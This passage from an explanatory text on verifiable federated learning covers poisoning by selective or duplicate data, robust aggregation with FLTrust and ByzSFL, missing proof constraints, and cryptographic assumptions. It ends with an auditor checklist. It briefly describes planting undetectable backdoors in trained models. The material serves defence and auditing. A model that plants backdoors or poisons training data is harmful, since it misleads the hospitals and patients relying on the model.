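Rizzini and colleagues note that a client can still poison the model by training correctly on harmful records that it validly registered. Signatures from an outside source, such as a laboratory, prevent a hospital from inventing or altering records, but the hospital can still choose which ones to register. With 10,000 genuine records, it could register only the 2,000 that suit its purpose. The laboratory can make this harder by also signing the total number of records it issued. The hospital then has to register that many or explain the difference.

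Inspections help where nobody signs the records. After the hospital registers its data, an auditor can pick positions at random and compare those records with the original files on site. If 5% of the records are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. The sample cannot show whether the data represent the patients the model will affect. George and colleagues also leave that question to data governance.

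An accepted proof does not show that the specification is good. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, clinic A's model would move from (1, 0) to (3, 1) and predict a 7-day stay for the patient who stayed 3 days. The clinic could prove this step as easily as a good one. A federation should therefore test its specification on public or synthetic data first, and have all members sign each new version. George and colleagues point out that regulators already expect developers of medical models that change after deployment to plan and test those changes in advance.

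### One party with several memberships

Suppose clinic C joins the federation three times and registers its one patient each time. Each membership trains honestly and arrives at (0.4, −0.2). The new shared slope is then

$$w = \frac{1(1.4) + 2(1.7) + 3(0.4)}{6} = 1.0$$

instead of 1.3, so the other clinics' training has had no effect on it. All five proofs are valid. The round number and client identity in each proof don't help, because every membership has its own identity. The commitments don't match either, since each contains a fresh random number.

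Rizzini and colleagues list deposits, participation quotas, attested identities and agreements between organisations as defences. For hospitals, the simplest defence is probably to accept one key per operating licence and check for common ownership. The federation can also limit any one owner's total weight.

To detect duplicate records, the laboratory can include a long random serial number in each record it signs. Clients publish a hash of each serial number and prove that the hash comes from a registered record. A record registered twice produces the same hash twice, but nobody can identify a patient by guessing the serial numbers.

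Identity checks also protect privacy. If a server fills a round with clients it controls, it can subtract their updates from the sum and recover the one real hospital's update, so the hospitals should check the membership list themselves before they send anything.

### Proving a robust weighting

A federation can also reduce the influence of suspicious updates. One method, FLTrust, uses a small trusted data set to compute a reference update $g^*$ in each round. Each client's update $g_i$ gets a score based on how closely its direction matches the reference:

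$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^* \cdot g_i}{\lVert g^*\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them, using the scores as weights.

Suppose the trusted record resembles clinic A's patient, so the reference is (0.4, 0.2). Clinics A and B score almost 1. If clinic C changes its patient's stay to 8 days, its update of (3, 1) scores 0.99, but rescaling shrinks it to (0.42, 0.14). The shared slope becomes 1.41, instead of 2.2 under plain averaging. But if clinic C is honest, its update points the other way and scores 0, so the model learns nothing from its patient. The trusted data therefore have to cover every kind of patient the federation serves.

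Secure aggregation makes these scores difficult to compute, because the server cannot see the updates. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, have the clients compute their own scores and prove them:

1. One server generates the keys and sends the clients the model and the reference update.
2. Each client calculates its score and its rescaled, weighted update. It encrypts both with Paillier encryption, which allows others to add encrypted numbers.
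3. The client makes a Groth16 proof that it calculated and encrypted these values correctly.
4. A second server checks the proofs, discards clients whose proofs fail, and adds up the remaining encrypted values.
5. The first server decrypts only the two totals, divides the total update by the total score, and changes the model accordingly.

Fan and colleagues timed the system on an ordinary desktop processor with two clients:

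| Parameters | Encrypting | Proving | Decrypting the totals | Upload per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 5.6 s | 1.3 s | 5.1 s | 9 MB |
| 304,000 | 76 s | 8.4 s | 78 s | 128 MB |

The proof is only 803 bytes, but the encrypted upload is 13 to 15 times as large as the unencrypted model that the first server sends back. With 128 clients and 19,000 parameters, the second server took 47 seconds to check the proofs and 18 seconds to add the updates. In a separate comparison at that model size, a round took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds when the server computed the scores on fully encrypted data. RoFL, which only limits the size of updates, took 122 to 131 seconds.

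In their ByzSFL experiments, Fan and colleagues measure time and traffic. For robustness, they rely on earlier results for FLTrust, which they say can withstand more than 90% malicious clients. ByzSFL does not prove that a client trained, so a free-rider can return the reference update itself and receive a score of 1. It also doesn't stop duplicate memberships, each of which adds its own score even if it has only one record.

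The two servers must also not collude, since together they could decrypt every client's update. Fan and colleagues suggest having independent organisations run them, under contracts and audits.

### Why the finished model still needs testing

Testing the final model instead of checking how each client trained can miss a backdoor, which stays inactive unless a test input contains its trigger. Rizzini and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A proof of training prevents a client from inserting such a backdoor by editing the weights directly. The client would have to introduce it through registered records, which an auditor can inspect.

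Proofs cannot replace testing, because a correctly trained model may still be inaccurate. George and colleagues note that a medical model can perform worse at a new site than at the sites that supplied its training data. The training proofs would all still be valid, but an ordinary test on the new site's patients could quickly reveal the problem. The federation should test the model separately for each hospital and patient group, since a good average can hide poor results for children or people with rare diseases.

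### What leaks outside the proof

Zero knowledge has a precise limit. In the definition that George and colleagues use, two clients with different private data produce proofs that nobody can feasibly tell apart, provided that their public values and the outcome are the same. The public values and the outcome can themselves reveal information:

- **The sum.** Each hospital can subtract its own update. With three hospitals, two that collude can recover the third's update exactly, however good the masks are.
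- **The final model.** Its predictions may reveal whether the training data included a particular person, especially if that person's record was unusual.
- **The number of records.** If a hospital's count falls by one the day after a patient withdraws consent, others may guess whose record it removed.
- **Acceptance or rejection.** If an auditor can keep choosing new thresholds for a loss between 0 and 1, ten yes-or-no answers narrow the hospital's loss to about a thousandth.

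Some of these leaks are easy to reduce. The hospital can keep its record count inside the proof and contribute it through a masked sum, so the server learns only the total. The federation can fix all thresholds in advance and refuse to run rounds with too few members.

Differential privacy limits what the sums and the final model reveal about any one record, even to someone who knows all the others. The limit has to cover the whole training run. By simple addition, 100 rounds with an ε of 0.1 each give a total of 10, which would allow one record to make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but either way an auditor should ask for the total across all rounds.

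The federation must also prove that the noise is genuine, because a malicious client could otherwise pass off harmful values as noise. Rizzini and colleagues place this check in the training proof if clients add the noise and in the aggregation proof if the server does. Two of the systems they review use verifiable random functions, which produce random-looking numbers and evidence that nobody chose them freely.

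Noise added to the updates does not hide record counts or test outcomes that the federation publishes separately. A privacy limit for single records also does not hide facts about a whole hospital, such as how common a disease is among its patients.

### A missing constraint

A proof system checks only the equations its designers wrote down. If they leave out a necessary equation, a client can get a false statement accepted without breaking any cryptography.

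Sharma found and fixed a gap in the linear regression verifier of the Delft protocol for tracing training data. In the protocol, the trainer commits to the prediction errors and proves that the gradient follows from them. But the verifier did not check that the errors matched the predictions and the true labels, so a trainer could have made up the errors.

At the starting model (1, 0), clinic B's errors are −1 and −2. If the clinic claims −1 and 5 instead, its gradient for *w* becomes 14 rather than −7, and its slope becomes −0.4 rather than 1.7. The gradient follows correctly from the false errors, so the incomplete verifier would accept it.

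The repaired verifier checks the errors against the inputs and labels at a random position, using the same straight-line extension as the matrix example. At position 3, the true errors extend to −2(−1) + 3(−2) = −4. The numbers of admissions, 1 and 3, extend to 7, and the stays, 2 and 5, extend to 11. The model predicts 7 there, and 7 − 11 = −4, which matches the true errors. The false errors extend to 17, so they fail the check. In the protocol's field of about 2<sup>255</sup> elements, a false list has a negligible chance of passing.

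A verifier that lacks a necessary check still accepts honest proofs, so tests with only honest proofs cannot show that the check is missing. Developers also have to try proofs with false error values, wrong remainders and mismatched commitments, and confirm that the verifier rejects them.

A proof can also leave a gap if it does not refer to the values the server receives. Fan and colleagues say that ByzSFL's proof covers the encryption, but their detailed protocol lists the reference update as the only public input. If the encrypted values are not public inputs too, a client could prove one score correct and send an encryption of a different one.

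The reported times also suggest that the measured proof leaves out the encryption. Each encrypted value is over 400 bytes long, and making one takes more than a thousand multiplications of numbers that size. Proving 304,000 such encryptions in 8.4 seconds on a desktop processor is implausible.

### Removing checks without creating gaps

Developers are tempted to remove constraints because each one adds to proving time. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how to remove them safely. They note that attackers have exploited missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions.

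Software assembles machine-learning circuits from standard parts, each with its own checks, so the circuits contain many redundant checks. For example, one layer may check that a number is between 0 and 1000 when the next layer already checks that it is between 0 and 100, which makes the wider check unnecessary.

Removing several checks at once is riskier. Take three constraints on ordinary whole numbers:

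$$x + y = 10, \qquad 0 \le x \le 10, \qquad 0 \le y \le 10$$

The limits on *y* follow from the sum and the limits on *x*, and vice versa. Either pair of limits can be removed, but if both were removed, *x* = 1000 and *y* = −990 would pass.

The tool by Xue and colleagues works out what each constraint implies about the possible values and records which constraints led to each conclusion. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints imply it, and it rejects circular arguments like the one above. On circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed an average of 25.5% of the constraints (at best 48.7%) and cut proving time by an average of 33.4% (at best 72.8%). Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints.

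These circuits prove the output of finished models, so the savings for training may differ. George and colleagues used EZKL, one of the two tools that generated the circuits, for their federated policies. The method also preserves any mistakes in the original circuit, such as a missing constraint.

### Setup secrets and hash functions

Anyone who knows the secret used to generate a circuit's keys can forge proofs that the verifier will accept, even if the circuit is correct. In ByzSFL, a single server runs the trusted setup, so that server could keep the secret. Sharma's prototype derives its setup from fixed text strings, so anyone with the code could recalculate the secret and forge proofs. This is acceptable for measuring speed but not for real use.

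A federation can instead create the keys jointly. Each hospital in turn multiplies the hidden secret by its own random number and deletes that number. Reconstructing the secret would require every hospital's number, so a hospital that deletes its own doesn't have to trust the others. With Groth16, the federation has to repeat part of this procedure whenever it changes the circuit. Some newer systems can use one setup for many circuits.

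Non-interactive proofs also depend on a hash function to replace the verifier's random challenge. Sharma's security argument treats the outputs of that function, SHA-256, as if they were truly random. This is a standard idealisation, but it only helps if the software hashes every commitment and public value. If the software leaves one out, a cheating prover may be able to change that value after seeing the challenge.

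### The December 2026 statement on cryptography

Proofs based on elliptic curves also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone found them.

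The companies describe them as no immediate threat to the public and say that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and are not publishing their methods.

The statement names no algorithms. Groth16 and KZG rely on pairings, a special operation on certain elliptic curves, and nobody without the details can tell whether the weaknesses affect them. A federation has no reason to discard its existing proofs on this evidence alone, but it should avoid building a system it cannot replace.

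Adopting the NIST standards would protect only part of such a system, because they cover encryption keys and digital signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs of computation. Researchers also need time to examine new methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not protecting any production systems.

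### What a break would expose

Suppose someone learns to recover the secret exponents behind elliptic-curve cryptography. The damage would differ between the parts of a federation:

| Part | After the break |
|---|---|
| Groth16 and KZG proofs | An attacker could forge proofs of false statements |
| Pedersen commitments | The contents stay hidden, but a cheat could claim different contents |
| Updates protected by elliptic-curve keys | Anyone who kept the messages could read them |
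| Merkle trees based on hashes | No change, as long as the hash function is secure |

A Pedersen commitment hides the committed value because any possible value could have produced it. In the earlier example with $g$ = 2, $h$ = 3 and remainders after division by 23, a client committed to 2 with the random number 1 and published 12. Committing to 3 with the random number 5 also gives 12. Finding this second pair requires knowing that 2<sup>8</sup> leaves a remainder of 3, and finding such an exponent should be infeasible with large numbers. If it became feasible, a dishonest client could find the second pair and claim that the commitment contained 3. An observer could find it too, but could not tell which value the client had used.

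The KZG commitments in the Delft protocol contain no random number, so an attacker can test guesses about the committed values even without breaking the cryptography. Sharma suggests adding random values to the commitments.

If someone found a weakness in the proof system, old proofs would lose some of their value as evidence. A log can show that a proof existed before the weakness became public, but someone may have known about it earlier. Hospitals should keep their records, seeds and local weights where the law allows, so they can prove important rounds again with another system. They should also commit to their data and updates with hashes from the start, because a broken commitment could no longer show which values they had used.

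Proof systems based only on hash functions, of which STARKs are the best known, would remain secure after this kind of break and need no trusted setup. However, STARK proofs are longer than Groth16 proofs. The server also cannot add hash commitments together as it can Pedersen commitments, so the federation would need a different way to link the proofs to secure aggregation. Bulletproofs and Hyrax need no trusted setup either, but they would still be vulnerable because they rely on elliptic curves or similar mathematics.

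George and colleagues recommend keeping a federation's rules separate from the cryptography that enforces them, so that the federation can replace one component without rewriting everything. They warn that doing so may still require changes to connected components.

### A checklist for the auditor

1. **Members:** Match every key to a legal entity, and look for common owners and duplicate records.
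2. **Data:** Find out who vouched for the records. Compare a random sample with the original files, and ask which records the hospital left out.
3. **Specification:** Ask for the results of trial runs. Confirm that every member approved the version named in the proofs.
4. **Statement:** For each promise the federation makes, find the equation that enforces it. Check that the public inputs include the exact commitments or encrypted values the server received.
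5. **Circuit:** Ask for an independent review and for tests with deliberately false witnesses. If developers removed constraints, ask for evidence that the remaining ones imply them.
6. **Setup and randomness:** Identify who created the proof keys and who contributed to the seeds. No single member should have controlled either.
7. **Log:** Verify the proofs again with independently obtained software. Check the reasons for rejections, and ask each hospital whether the log contains everything it submitted.
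8. **Privacy:** List everything the federation published, including counts and test outcomes. Ask for the total ε over all rounds and the smallest number of clients in any sum.
9. **Model:** Test it on data from each hospital, from important patient groups and from at least one site outside the federation.
10. **Cryptography:** List the assumptions behind every proof, commitment, signature and encrypted message. Ask how the federation would replace each one, and which old messages a break would expose.
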